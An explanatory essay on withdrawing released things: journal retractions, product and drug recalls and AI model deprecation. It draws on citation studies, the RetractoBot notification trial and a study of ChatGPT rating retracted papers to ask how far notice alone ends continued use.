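# What retracted papers and recalled products teach about deprecating released AI models

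## What it means to withdraw something already released

A withdrawal is any act meant to end the use of something its maker or publisher has already released. Journals retract published papers, manufacturers recall cribs and medicines, and AI companies deprecate models that customers have built into their software. The announcement takes a day, but use can go on for years because other people already have the paper in their files, the crib in a bedroom, or the model's name in a program that nobody has looked at since it started working. Use ends only when those people act or something prevents them from continuing.

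### Papers, products, drugs and models

A retraction is a journal's public statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. At the publisher Elsevier, according to *Retractions in scientific publishing*, editors or members of the journal's ethics committee first consult the company's research-integrity staff, and authors who want to retract their own paper write to the editor. The journal decides whether to retract the paper, then publishes a separate notice. Databases, hosting platforms and libraries keep their own records of the paper, so each must update its status too. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from the US standards body NISO, explains how. The paper usually stays readable. Taking down the full text is rare, and NISO reserves it for cases such as a court order or a risk to privacy or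 public health. Retracting a paper or taking it down doesn't change PDFs that readers have already saved.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for recalls of household goods. It counts any programme of repair, replacement or refund as a recall. CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall* explains that staff use the word for corrective actions generally because the public and the media respond to it more readily. Most recalls are voluntary, but the firm rarely acts alone. In a typical defect case, according to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, agency staff make a preliminary finding of hazard, negotiate a plan with the firm and monitor how the firm carries it out. If the firm has owners' names and addresses, it can notify them directly; otherwise it relies on news releases, websites and posters in shops. Nothing happens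 to the product until the owner sends for the repair kit, returns it or throws it out.

Companies also start most drug recalls. The company proposes whether the recall should reach wholesalers, pharmacies or patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the proposal against its own assessment of the danger, as Ileana Elder describes in FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*. The federal regulation *Recall communications* (eCFR) requires the company to notify the customers it supplied directly. Recalls generally extend to patients only in Class I, where the drug could plausibly cause serious harm or death. Recalls in the two milder classes generally remove the drug from sale but deliberately leave patients with the medicine they have. Those patients can generally keep taking it, according to FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals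 and industry*, and in some cases stopping would hurt them more than the defect.

Deprecation is an AI provider's announcement that it will shut down a model or an endpoint, the network address through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Here the provider decides by itself. OpenAI gives each model one of three states: active; deprecated, which means that the model still works but has a shutdown date; and shutdown, when the standard interface for developers (the API) stops accepting requests for it. The company emails customers who are actively using the model and posts the date in its documentation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has "retired" for the final state, and a request to a retired Claude model returns an error. The time between announcement and shutdown is the notice period, which runs from weeks to months. Customers never had a copy to give back. The provider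 may well keep its own: in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) the company promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run it.)

Stopping new supply is different from ending existing use, and usually easier. The first steps in CPSC's *Recall Checklist* are to stop production, isolate the inventory, tell distributors to stop selling, and contact anyone who has a shipment in transit. The firm or its trading partners still hold all of those goods. US drug rules in the eCFR have a separate term, stock recovery, for products that never left the firm's control, and exclude it from the definition of a recall. None of these measures affects a crib that a family already owns. Retraction is weaker still, because the journal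 normally keeps supplying the paper, with a label attached.

### Hosted models and open weights

Whether an AI developer can end existing use of a model depends mostly on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to the provider or a partner cloud company, and customers send requests to an endpoint. Because the provider supplies each answer on request, it can end all use of that endpoint immediately by no longer responding, even if some customers haven't read the email announcing the shutdown.

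When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download, copy, run and adapt its parameters. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on such models, concludes that nobody can contain them after release. The developer can remove one source of supply by deleting the download page, but it cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

Shutdown is also the bluntest tool available to a provider that hosts its model. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed milder measures for a developer that discovers a danger after release: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs or removing features, and prohibiting certain applications. They designed these measures for models to which the developer, or another party upstream of the user, still controls access, and judged the same restrictions "largely unenforceable"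 for open-source models.

Many arrangements fall between the two. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services offer Claude models but set their own retirement dates, so a version that Anthropic has retired on its own API may still answer requests there. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app in February 2026 but kept it available to developers. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over partners that have access to the weights, on the premise that developers can shut down a model only where they control it.

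Derivatives, which are datasets or models made from other ones, widen the gap between withdrawing a hosted model and withdrawing an open-weight one. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, training it further on their own examples, the resulting model stays on the provider's servers. OpenAI shuts such versions down on the same schedule as the base model. A derivative of an open-weight model can keep running after the original is withdrawn. Scholarship has a comparable problem with reviews that pool the results of many papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, now treats reliance on retracted work as grounds for retracting the review as well, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, but someone still has to find those reviews one by one.

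### Routine retirement and withdrawal for hazard

Providers mostly retire models because they are old and cost money to run. Anthropic says it has to retire old models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to how many it serves. Every entry in its deprecation history, which goes back to September 2024, names a replacement model, and none mentions a hazard.

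A hazardous model version is a released version whose continued use carries a serious risk of harm. Several practices that make sense for routine retirement can prolong that risk. A long notice period gives customers time to test a replacement, but it also keeps the dangerous model in use for longer. OpenAI allows for this by promising its minimum notice periods "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline." It also offers some developers the chance to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model running after the shutdown date, which is reasonable when the model is merely old but would undermine a safety withdrawal. The same applies to Anthropic's hope of one day making past models public again.

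The reason for a withdrawal also affects who suffers from delay. If a developer ignores a routine deprecation, their software breaks, and the loss falls largely on them and their customers. If the model is hazardous, a developer who keeps using it can harm people who have never heard of it. Drug regulation makes a similar distinction. When a firm removes stock for ordinary rotation and has not violated the law, the removal counts as a "market withdrawal", not a recall.

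### How much use remains

Where the withdrawing party can do no more than give notice, everything depends on a chain of steps that other people take. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012), a staff report to Congress on crib and stroller recalls, borrowed a twelve-step version of this chain from research on persuasion, running from exposure to the message, through understanding and remembering it, to action. Fewer consumers pass each step than the one before. Three steps are enough for a rough calculation. Let *r* be the share of users whom the notice reaches, *m* the share of those who recognise that it concerns their own copy, and *a* the share of those who then act on it. Under notice alone:

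**share withdrawn = r × m × a**

The middle factor is easy to overlook. A patient who hears about a drug recall must still compare the lot number on the bottle with the number in the notice. Developers face the same task. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user was unsure whether the deprecation of `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` also covered `gpt-5-mini`. Another user replied that it did, because the short name points to the dated version. On the last factor, CPSC staff say that before acting, consumers weigh how serious the risk looks, what the product cost, how much trouble the remedy involves and how long they would have to do without the product.

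Now suppose that the withdrawing party can stop some use by its own act, without anyone's cooperation. Call that fraction *k*, the share under control. Notice then matters only for the rest:

**remaining use = (1 − k)(1 − r × m × a)**

In an example with invented numbers, a product has 10,000 users who all use it equally. The notice reaches 60% of them (6,000). Of these, 80% recognise that it concerns them (4,800), and half of those act on it (2,400). So r × m × a = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and 7,600 people keep using the product. If the withdrawing party could instead cut off 90% of use directly, only 1,000 users would be outside its control. The notice would lead 240 of them to stop, leaving 760, or 7.6% of the original use.

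Better notice has a limited effect. Raising the reach in this example from 60% to 90%, with no direct control, still leaves 6,400 users. Even a remarkable campaign that achieved 90% on all three factors would leave 27% of use in place.

The calculation assumes that improving one factor leaves the others unchanged, and that users outside the withdrawing party's control respond to notice as readily as users within it would. The second assumption looks especially doubtful, because users the party can't control also tend to be harder to contact. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, but it tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves and not to rely on an email. Someone who downloaded open weights from a mirror site may not be on anyone's contact list. If the notice reached only 20% of the 1,000 uncontrolled users in the example, 920 would carry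 on instead of 760.

Willingness to act also varies. A parent whose child sleeps in a defective crib wants the hazard gone, but someone who uses a model precisely because it will help with something dangerous wants to keep it, so *a* is zero for that person. The formula counts only existing users, so it understates how much remains in use wherever supply continues and new people can start.

### What each field counts

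Studies of withdrawal measure whatever leaves a record, which for papers means citations made after the retraction. Citation counts are a poor measure of harm. They can include citations that warn against the retracted paper, and they miss doctors who change a prescription after reading it.

The measure for product recalls is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that the firm has repaired, replaced or refunded. GAO points out that it misses people who throw a cheap item away. Someone who bins a recalled fast-food toy has removed the hazard as thoroughly as someone who returns it, but the toy counts as uncorrected. The rate can also overstate how well a recall reached consumers. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate for CPSC recalls that combines corrections by manufacturers, distributors and shops with those by consumers, so a firm that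 catches most of its stock in the warehouse can report a high rate even if the units in people's homes stay there.

Injury trends after a recall probably matter more than the response rate. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* lists mitigating the hazard first in its definition of success, and a speaker opening the agency's 2017 workshop asked whether injury trends were the more important measure (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). But serious injuries from any one product are usually few, and a fall in their number may come from the recall or from the product wearing out.

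Outside researchers can search public code for programs that still name a retired version of an AI model, and for edits that replace the name, but some of that code never runs, and most commercial code is private. The provider's own request logs are better evidence. If they show no requests to a closed endpoint, that is good evidence that its use has ended but weak evidence that the harm has, since a customer may have moved to a replacement with the same flaw. Downloaded weights have no central log. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found misuse of open-weight models harder both to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, so a developer that withdraws such a model may never learn how many copies are still running.

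## Retracted papers: how far citation falls and why it continues

Retraction is close to a pure test of withdrawal by notice, because the journal controls almost none of the copies in circulation. Citations are dated, so researchers can measure how far they fall after a retraction. They have done so many times, with results ranging from a collapse in citations to no effect.

### Estimates that disagree

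Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared retracted biomedical papers with the articles published immediately before and after them in the same journals. Clancy reports in *Does Science Self-Correct?* that the retracted papers received 45% as many citations as their neighbours within a year of retraction, and later 20%. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2021) put the average loss over the whole period after retraction at 65% of yearly citations, and cite a later study of the same kind that found 69%.

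*Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports* (Fairhurst, Torgerson and Mott, 2018) tracked monthly citations of 218 retracted trial reports from two years before retraction to two years after. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far later counts depart from it. Citations dropped 22.9% in the month after retraction (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 38.2%), and then by a further 1.9% a month relative to the expected trend. Matched trials that had not been retracted showed no significant fall.

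Studd, Avenell, Grey and Bolland (2026), however, found little evidence that a notice of any type, including retraction, had a meaningful effect on citations, as Retraction Watch reports in *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. They tracked citations to 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher at Kashan University of Medical Sciences in Iran. In 2019 they had reported all 172 to the journals, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and other problems. The journals retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern (formal warnings that stop short of retraction) to 38, posted some other notice on 41, and left 70 unmarked. Citations to papers with and without notices peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the same way.

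### What could reconcile them

The estimates disagree partly because they refer to different points in time. The 22.9% fall covers only the first month. If the further loss of 1.9% a month compounds for 24 months, citations end at about half the expected level (0.771 × 0.981²⁴ ≈ 0.49).

The choice of controls accounts for more of it. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with unretracted papers from the same journal and year. The retracted papers had 0.66 times the controls' citations one year after the retraction year and 0.47 times two years after, which looks like a fall of 53%. But before retraction they had been *more* popular than the controls, with about 1.3 times as many citations. Measured against that head start, the second-year figure is 0.47 / 1.3 ≈ 0.36, a fall of 64%, close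 to the figure from Furman's team. (The adjustment assumes that the head start would have lasted.)

Raw citation counts without controls can mislead in either direction. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports a median of 4.0 citations before retraction and 1.0 after, but papers are cited less as they age anyway. Of the 887 papers in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, about 30% were cited more after retraction than before. Publishers had retracted many paper-mill articles soon after publication, so some of these papers probably had little time to be cited before retraction.

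Field explains less than one might expect. Furman's team, Fairhurst's and Studd's all studied biomedical or health research, and they still disagree.

Publicity seems a more likely explanation. Fairhurst and colleagues found that trials by authors with many retractions lost 48.2% of their citations at once, while other trials showed no immediate change and then lost 1.8% a month. Trials by notorious authors can therefore strongly affect an average, and they make up a large share of retracted trials. *Top-cited scientists linked to quarter of retracted RCTs* (Chipman, 2026) describes an analysis in which six researchers account for 22% of all retracted randomised trials.

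In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) propose that news of a retraction spreads best when many people already know the finding, because it mainly interests those people. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with controls from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly the same number of citations up to the retraction. The more citations a paper had before retraction, the more it lost afterwards. The relative loss mostly grew too, though some of the differences between groups were not significant.

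Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a different association for press coverage in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*. Among individually retracted articles, those with at least four news mentions after retraction gained citations relative to similar retracted articles with none. Some of the new citations may well be criticism, since the team did not separate critical citations from approving ones. Even so, it is hard to say that publicity simply helps. Publicity also doesn't explain the Asemi case, because Fairhurst's numbers suggest that an author with 23 retractions should have seen a sharp drop in citations.

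Delay is the most plausible explanation so far, though nobody has isolated its effect. The notices on Asemi's papers came on average five years after publication, about when citations to such trials peak and begin to fall anyway. By then, the four researchers told Retraction Watch, the trials were probably embedded in the literature and in databases. Most of the retractions that Furman's team studied came within two years. A theoretical argument points the other way. In the network model that Memon and colleagues set out to test, people hear of a retraction only after they have heard the false finding, so a late retraction reaches more people who care about it and spreads better. Their data concern how widely known a finding is, not delay itself.

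The Asemi study also has limits. Only 23 of the papers were fully retracted, so most of the notices it tested were weaker ones. The comparison papers were also by Asemi, and readers who had stopped trusting him would stop citing those too. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) found a similar spillover in *Retractions*: papers on topics close to a retracted one lose 5% to 10% of their citations. An effect of that size could blur a small difference but could hardly hide a fall of 60%. Jodi Schneider, who studies retraction at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubts that the result generalises. The researchers reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Her doubt still seems partly right to me, because all the trials were by one author.

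Formal retraction seems to reduce citations in a way that contrary evidence alone does not. Coupé and Reed examined 204 economics papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, just over half of them without success. They found no sign that a failed replication reduced a paper's citations. The comparison is only suggestive, because economics is a different field and a failed replication is less definite than a retraction.

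### What the later citations say

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that biomedical articles rarely mention the retraction when they cite a retracted paper. They collected 13,252 citation contexts (sentences or table cells that cite a retracted paper) from open-access articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. They searched each context and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", looked for citations of the retraction notice itself, and read the hits by hand. Only 722 contexts (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, even though a single mention in an article counted for all its citations of that paper.

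Citations acknowledge a retraction much more often when the case is famous. Hsiao and Schneider cite earlier work which found that, after the journal fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 71.7% of citations to it acknowledged the retraction. The share was 47.5% for two retracted Covid-19 papers. Publicity may therefore change what authors write about a retracted paper more than whether they cite it.

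An author who cites a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction hasn't necessarily relied on its result. Clancy reports that Furman's team read the later citations to 20 retracted papers and found that, in most cases, the citing author either seemed aware of the retraction or did not build on the findings. Some cited the paper only to show that a topic was interesting. But readers can't tell from an unmarked citation that the paper has been retracted.

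The citations are also spread unevenly. Half the retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data had two or fewer citations after the year of retraction, while one had 844. The problem looks small as a share of the literature, although where the citations appear matters more. Mohasel Arjomandi found that about 0.5% of biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023 cite at least one paper retracted in an earlier year.

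### Reviews, guidelines and Wikipedia

Doctors usually rely on systematic reviews, and on guidelines that draw on them, rather than on single trials. A systematic review gathers the trials on a question and often pools their results in a meta-analysis. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, known as the VITALITY study, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced 1,330 retracted trials through these reviews and guidelines. They found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of the retracted trials. They then reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses and recalculated the results without the retracted trials.

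Removing the retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most fragile. In one comparison of two drugs against nausea, 19 trials gave a risk ratio of 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.77). Without the retracted trials, only three remained and the ratio was 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33), so the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared.

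Most conclusions held when the retracted trials were removed, but a substantial minority changed. Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews with seriously affected results, and 157 guidelines or similar documents that used evidence from those reviews. Those documents did not necessarily rely on the affected results. A guideline on nausea after surgery, for example, drew on the review just described but did not use that particular result. Xu and colleagues also state that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews, but this average covers only the 312 trials that reached a meta-analysis, fewer than a quarter of the total.

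Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38.3%) appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers could have found out by checking. The rest appeared before any of their trials had been retracted, so no notice could have stopped the reviewers from using the data. Someone would have had to correct those reviews later, and most of the affected reviews carry no correction.

Wikipedia's volunteers can change a page at any time, but they too are slow to correct citations of retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 such citations through the revision histories of English Wikipedia pages and classed 845 (71.6%) as problematic. Editors had added 608 of these before the retraction and 237 after it without a warning in the text. The study used a strict test, counting a citation as corrected only if editors removed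 it or added a visible warning to the article's main text. A label in the reference list did not count.

By October 2024 editors had not corrected 278 of the 845, or 32.9%. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from the retraction or from when the citation was added to the page, whichever came later. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Correction was faster for papers that had drawn heavy attention on Twitter before the retraction and slower for papers with many academic citations, although Memon's team had found that those papers lose the most citations in journals. Shi's team suggests that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

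Laura Kurek, a Wikipedia researcher at the University of Michigan, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* that retracted work makes up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers cited on Wikipedia. Shi replied that the share is low because retractions are rare, not because Wikipedia avoids bad science. Shi's point is more useful for judging whether a withdrawal works, because that depends on what happens to the retracted papers, not on their share of all cited papers.

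### Why authors keep citing

Part of the delay comes before a retraction notice exists. The articles that Zheng and colleagues studied were retracted an average of about two and a half years after publication. Papers with honest mistakes took 783 days on average, and those with falsified or manipulated content took 1,142, because allegations of misconduct take longer to investigate. Until a paper is retracted, other researchers download it, cite it and pool its data with data from other studies. In Hsiao and Schneider's full collection, 59% of the citation contexts date from before the year of retraction, when no notice could have prevented them.

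When the retraction notice appears, many manuscripts that cite the paper are already with journals. One study of medical journals found a median of 224 days between submission and publication, and a maximum of 1,034. This delay is probably why citations often rise in the year of retraction. It cannot explain much of the citation that continues years later, and Hsiao and Schneider reduced its effect on their count by starting in the calendar year after retraction.

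News of a retraction often fails to pass from the publisher to the indexes where researchers search. Hsiao and Schneider describe a check of 150 retracted papers in which publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs as retracted. PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature, labelled all 150 records, while the nursing index CINAHL labelled none. Milder notices reach the indexes even less often. Studd and colleagues say that the publishers Springer Nature and Thieme posted many editors' notes on the web pages of Asemi's trials, but that indexes did not pick them up.

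Even a perfect label would reach only people who look at the record again, and an author who saved the PDF three years ago has no reason to look. Zheng and colleagues propose this as one cause of continued citation, though they did not measure it. The ophthalmology data fit this explanation, since papers with "retraction" in the title had the same median number of later citations as papers without it. In a trial that notified authors directly, reported at the Peer Review Congress, 80.6% of those who replied had not known of the retractions.

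Some authors cite a retracted paper without opening it. They can copy a claim and its reference from an earlier article or review, which doesn't carry the retraction notice. Authors can also repeat the claim without citing the retracted paper. In a case study that Hsiao and Schneider recount, researchers looked at 35 papers that described a retracted paper's methods or results, and then at 161 papers that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, a kind of use that counts of direct citations miss.

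Other authors know about the retraction and cite the paper anyway, often for good reason. Among the 722 citing passages that acknowledged a retraction, the most common purpose was to describe related work, and some authors were explaining why they had excluded the paper from a review. Other citations come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated papers. Mohasel Arjomandi cites an analysis of 416 paper-mill articles retracted in 2022, about 42% of which cited, or were cited by, another retracted paper. Better retraction notices are unlikely to change the citation habits of people who invent their results.

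On this evidence, retraction often reduces citations but does not end them. In the large matched biomedical samples, citations fell by roughly half or more within two years.

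## The RetractoBot trial and other attempts to stop citation of retracted papers

If authors cite retracted papers because they haven't heard of the retraction, the remedy is to tell them. Published reference lists show who has cited a paper, so a journal or anyone else can notify those authors directly instead of waiting for them to see a public notice. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built RetractoBot to do this by email. According to the institute's *RetractoBot*, the program's designers knew of tools that check references during writing or submission, but of no other project that contacted people about papers they had already cited.

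### A quarter of a million emails

In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested the program in a randomised trial. They assigned 7,958 retracted articles to an intervention group and 7,963 to a control group, all listed in PubMed and published since 2000. RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited an article in the intervention group and whose addresses were public, but sent no emails about the control group. Between 8 January and 7 February 2024, it delivered 246,749 emails, about 31 for each article in the intervention group.

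The team waited three months for manuscripts already in press to appear, then counted new citations from 8 May 2024 to 7 May 2025. Because the team randomly chose which articles to send emails about, it didn't have to search for suitable control papers. The difficulty of finding such papers explains much of the disagreement over how much retraction itself reduces citations.

The emails made no detectable difference. The estimated effect on the citation rate was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), and the result held in every sensitivity analysis the team had planned in advance. The trial's abstract doesn't give the unit, but the team used a negative binomial model, which normally works with the logarithm of the rate. If the estimate is on that scale, citations fell by 0.7%, with an interval from a 5.4% fall to a 4.2% rise. If it instead means citations per article, the emails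 prevented about 56 citations in a year.

The emails included a survey question, and 12,631 of the 15,667 people who answered it (80.6%) said they had not known about any of the retractions in their email. Only about one email in 16 produced an answer, so the percentage may not hold for everyone who received one. But the citation rate barely changed, even though more than 12,000 people said they had learned something new.

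### Why telling people changed so little

Most new citations of a retracted paper may come from people who have not cited it before. A researcher might cite a trial in the one article where it is relevant and never need it again. RetractoBot would have had no reason to contact the next person who cites it.

A survey of anaesthesia research offers indirect support. *Inappropriate Citation of Retracted Articles in Anesthesiology and Intensive Care Medicine Publications* (De Cassai, Geraldini and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,402 articles and book chapters that cited retracted work in the field after its retraction. The median gap between retraction and citation was three years. About three-quarters of the retracted work had appeared in journals of anaesthesia or intensive care, but only 28% of the publications citing it had. Many of the later citers therefore seem to come from outside the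 original readership. This is weak evidence because the survey didn't compare them with people who cited the same papers before retraction, who may have been just as likely to come from outside that readership.

A little arithmetic shows how much the hypothesis could explain. Let *p* be the share of next year's citations that come from people who received an email, and *e* the share of those citations that the email prevents. Then:

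**fall in citations = p × e**

Suppose that emailed authors account for 10% of the next year's citations and that the email stops half of those. Citations then fall by 5%, which is within the trial's confidence interval if the figures are on a log scale. If emailed authors instead account for half of the citations, the email can have stopped at most about 11% of theirs. The trial is therefore compatible with an email that works well on people who seldom cite the paper again, and with one that most recipients ignore. Counting how many later citations came from emailed authors would help distinguish these two possibilities, but the published abstract doesn't report that number.

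De Cassai's survey gives some reason to think that *e* is low as well. The team emailed the corresponding authors and got 417 usable replies. Of these respondents, 372 (89%) had not known that the paper was retracted, even though about half of that group had a strategy for spotting retracted articles and 70% had at least one author checking the references before submission. Most blamed journals or databases for failing to mark the retraction, and 11% had used a stored copy. Two-thirds of the unaware authors didn't think that the retracted article had played a role in their study design or their discussion of results. An author who mentions a paper only in passing has little reason to remember an email about it. (These are also the answers one would expect from people explaining an embarrassing mistake, so they may overstate both the ignorance and the unimportance of the citation.)

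The design of RetractoBot's trial could also have hidden an effect. The team randomised articles rather than people, so the same author could have cited articles in both groups. If an email about an article in the intervention group prompted that author to check the rest of their library, citations would fall in the control group too. Alerts in citation software, which DeVito and colleagues suggest may already be having an effect, would also reduce citations in both groups, leaving fewer for the emails to prevent.

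Counting citations would also miss recipients who stopped relying on a treatment because of the email. The trial sent all its emails within a month and covered papers published over more than two decades, so many emails probably concerned old retractions. Emails sent on the day of the retraction might work better. The Bennett Institute also planned a 24-month follow-up, which could detect a slower effect.

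*FLoRA-Notify* is the protocol for a newer trial that will email researchers who have posted preprints, which are papers made public before journal publication and can still be revised. The emails will be about attempts by other researchers to replicate a study that the preprint cites. Success means that the same preprint later cites the replication or drops the original study. The trial will randomise whole networks of co-authors together, which should reduce the problem of one person belonging to both groups. It concerns replications, not retractions, and has no results yet.

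### Asking authors to correct their own reviews

When a systematic review or clinical guideline already includes a retracted trial, the warning should go to the people who wrote the review or guideline, not to whoever might cite the trial next. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tried this with 27 retracted trials on osteoporosis and neurology, all from one research group. Three members of Avenell and Bolland's team also worked on the study of Asemi's papers.

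Eighty-eight reviews and guidelines had used the trials as evidence without acknowledging the retraction. Two researchers independently judged how removing the retracted trials would affect the findings. In 45 of the 88, the findings would probably change, and in 39 of those they would change substantially. These citations were more serious than the passing mentions that make up much of ordinary citation.

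Two of the publications were corrected before the team sent any emails. For each of the other 86, the team emailed either the contact author alone or up to three authors, and either included the journal's editor or didn't. The team sent up to three emails to anyone who didn't reply, all in the autumn of 2020.

Emails about 44 of the 86 publications got a reply. Emailing three authors got a reply in 62% of cases, compared with 40% when only the contact author was emailed. Including the editor made little difference (52% compared with 48%). A year after the emails, only nine publications had been corrected. Publications were no more likely to be corrected when more people were emailed or when the findings were expected to change more, but with so few corrections the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

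This result is harder to excuse than RetractoBot's because the emails reached people who could correct a specific document. At least half of them evidently read the message, but only about one document in ten was corrected. To correct a review, someone has to rerun the analysis and persuade the journal to publish the correction, sometimes for an article more than ten years old, and the authors gain little from it. An email can inform them of the problem, but it doesn't give them the time or incentive to fix it. Avenell and colleagues conclude that journals should mark such publications until the authors resolve the problem, which would at least warn readers.

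On Wikipedia, RetractionBot, a separate program from RetractoBot, adds a notice to the reference list of a page that cites a retracted paper. Shi and colleagues found that, at any given time, a flagged citation was 2.34 times as likely to be corrected as an unflagged one, after adjusting for features of the paper and the page. The flag itself did not count as a correction. The number of people who had edited the page made no significant difference to the likelihood of correction.

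The Wikipedia figure is observational, and flagged citations may differ from unflagged ones in ways the adjustment missed. Still, a flag could plausibly work better than an email because it stays beside the error, where any editor can see it and fix it in a minute, while an email depends on one busy person.

### Checks at the moment of citing

A check at the time of writing can warn whoever is about to cite a retracted paper, without having to predict who that will be. Reference managers, the programs in which researchers store papers and format bibliographies, can compare a user's library with Retraction Watch's database of retractions. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* describes how the free program marks retracted papers in the user's list and, if the user tries to cite one from a word processor, displays a warning and asks for confirmation. Zotero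 checks again whenever the user updates the citations in a document, so it can catch a paper retracted during the writing, even one that a co-author added.

EndNote, a commercial rival, introduced similar notifications in November 2021, according to infoDOCKET's *EndNote Adds Retraction Watch Notification Integration* (2021). *Resource Review* reports that EndNote 21 scans the library each time it opens and warns users when they cite a retracted paper in a Word document, but only for users with a free online account.

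*Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports that Zotero or EndNote would have identified every retracted paper it studied, including those that the website supplying them had failed to label. But Zotero's alerts work only for items with a DOI or a PubMed number, which covers about three-quarters of the Retraction Watch data. Authors who type references by hand or use other software don't see the alerts.

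Tests can show whether reference-manager alerts catch retracted papers, but no study seems to have measured whether the alerts reduce citations in practice. *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, by Cabanac and Weber-Boer, reports that the number of articles citing already retracted work rose from 674 in 2005 to 13,927 in 2024, or from about 0.18% to 1.4% of all articles in the field. This trend is discouraging, but it can't show whether the alerts work. Publishers also retracted far more papers over that period, which left more of them to cite, and citations might have risen faster without the alerts.

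Journals could make the check compulsory by screening every reference list before accepting a manuscript. Cabanac and Weber-Boer found that four companies (Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Frontiers) now own the journals that published 52% of the articles citing retracted work, so action by a few publishers could address a large share of the problem. The publisher Karger and the manuscript system ScholarOne have started to build in such checks, according to SMU Libraries.

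Many journals don't ask authors to check whether the papers they cite have been retracted, although the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires authors to do so. In April 2024, Ferraro, Cashin and colleagues examined the author guidelines of 40 leading pain and anaesthesia journals for *An Audit and Feedback Intervention to Reduce Inappropriate Citation of Retracted Literature*. Only three told authors to check, although 21 of the journals had signed up to the committee's rules. The team emailed each editor-in-chief the journal's score, a comparison with other journals and a template to copy. Six months later, the number had risen to eight. The study had no control group, but correspondence with two of the journals confirmed that the email had prompted the change. The team did not measure whether the new instructions reduced citations of retracted papers, and they may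 not have, since many of De Cassai's respondents had checked and still missed the retraction.

Both manual checks and automatic screening depend on someone recording the retraction where others can find it. The NISO recommended practice on retractions is meant to make this routine. It specifies what information publishers should create when they retract a paper, how they should pass it on, and how databases should display it. This addresses the failure that De Cassai's respondents complained of most. But NISO approved the practice only in June 2024, and every part of it is optional. According to slides by Caitlin Bakker of the University of Regina, a standing committee was still collecting questions about implementation and promoting adoption.

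### Chatbots as a new route

A chatbot trained on text that includes a paper may repeat the paper's findings long after the journal has retracted it. The reader can receive those findings without seeing the paper, its title or its retraction label.

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) examined 217 papers that had attracted heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections or other published concerns. In September 2024 the team asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of each paper 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Nearly three-quarters of the papers had average scores between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

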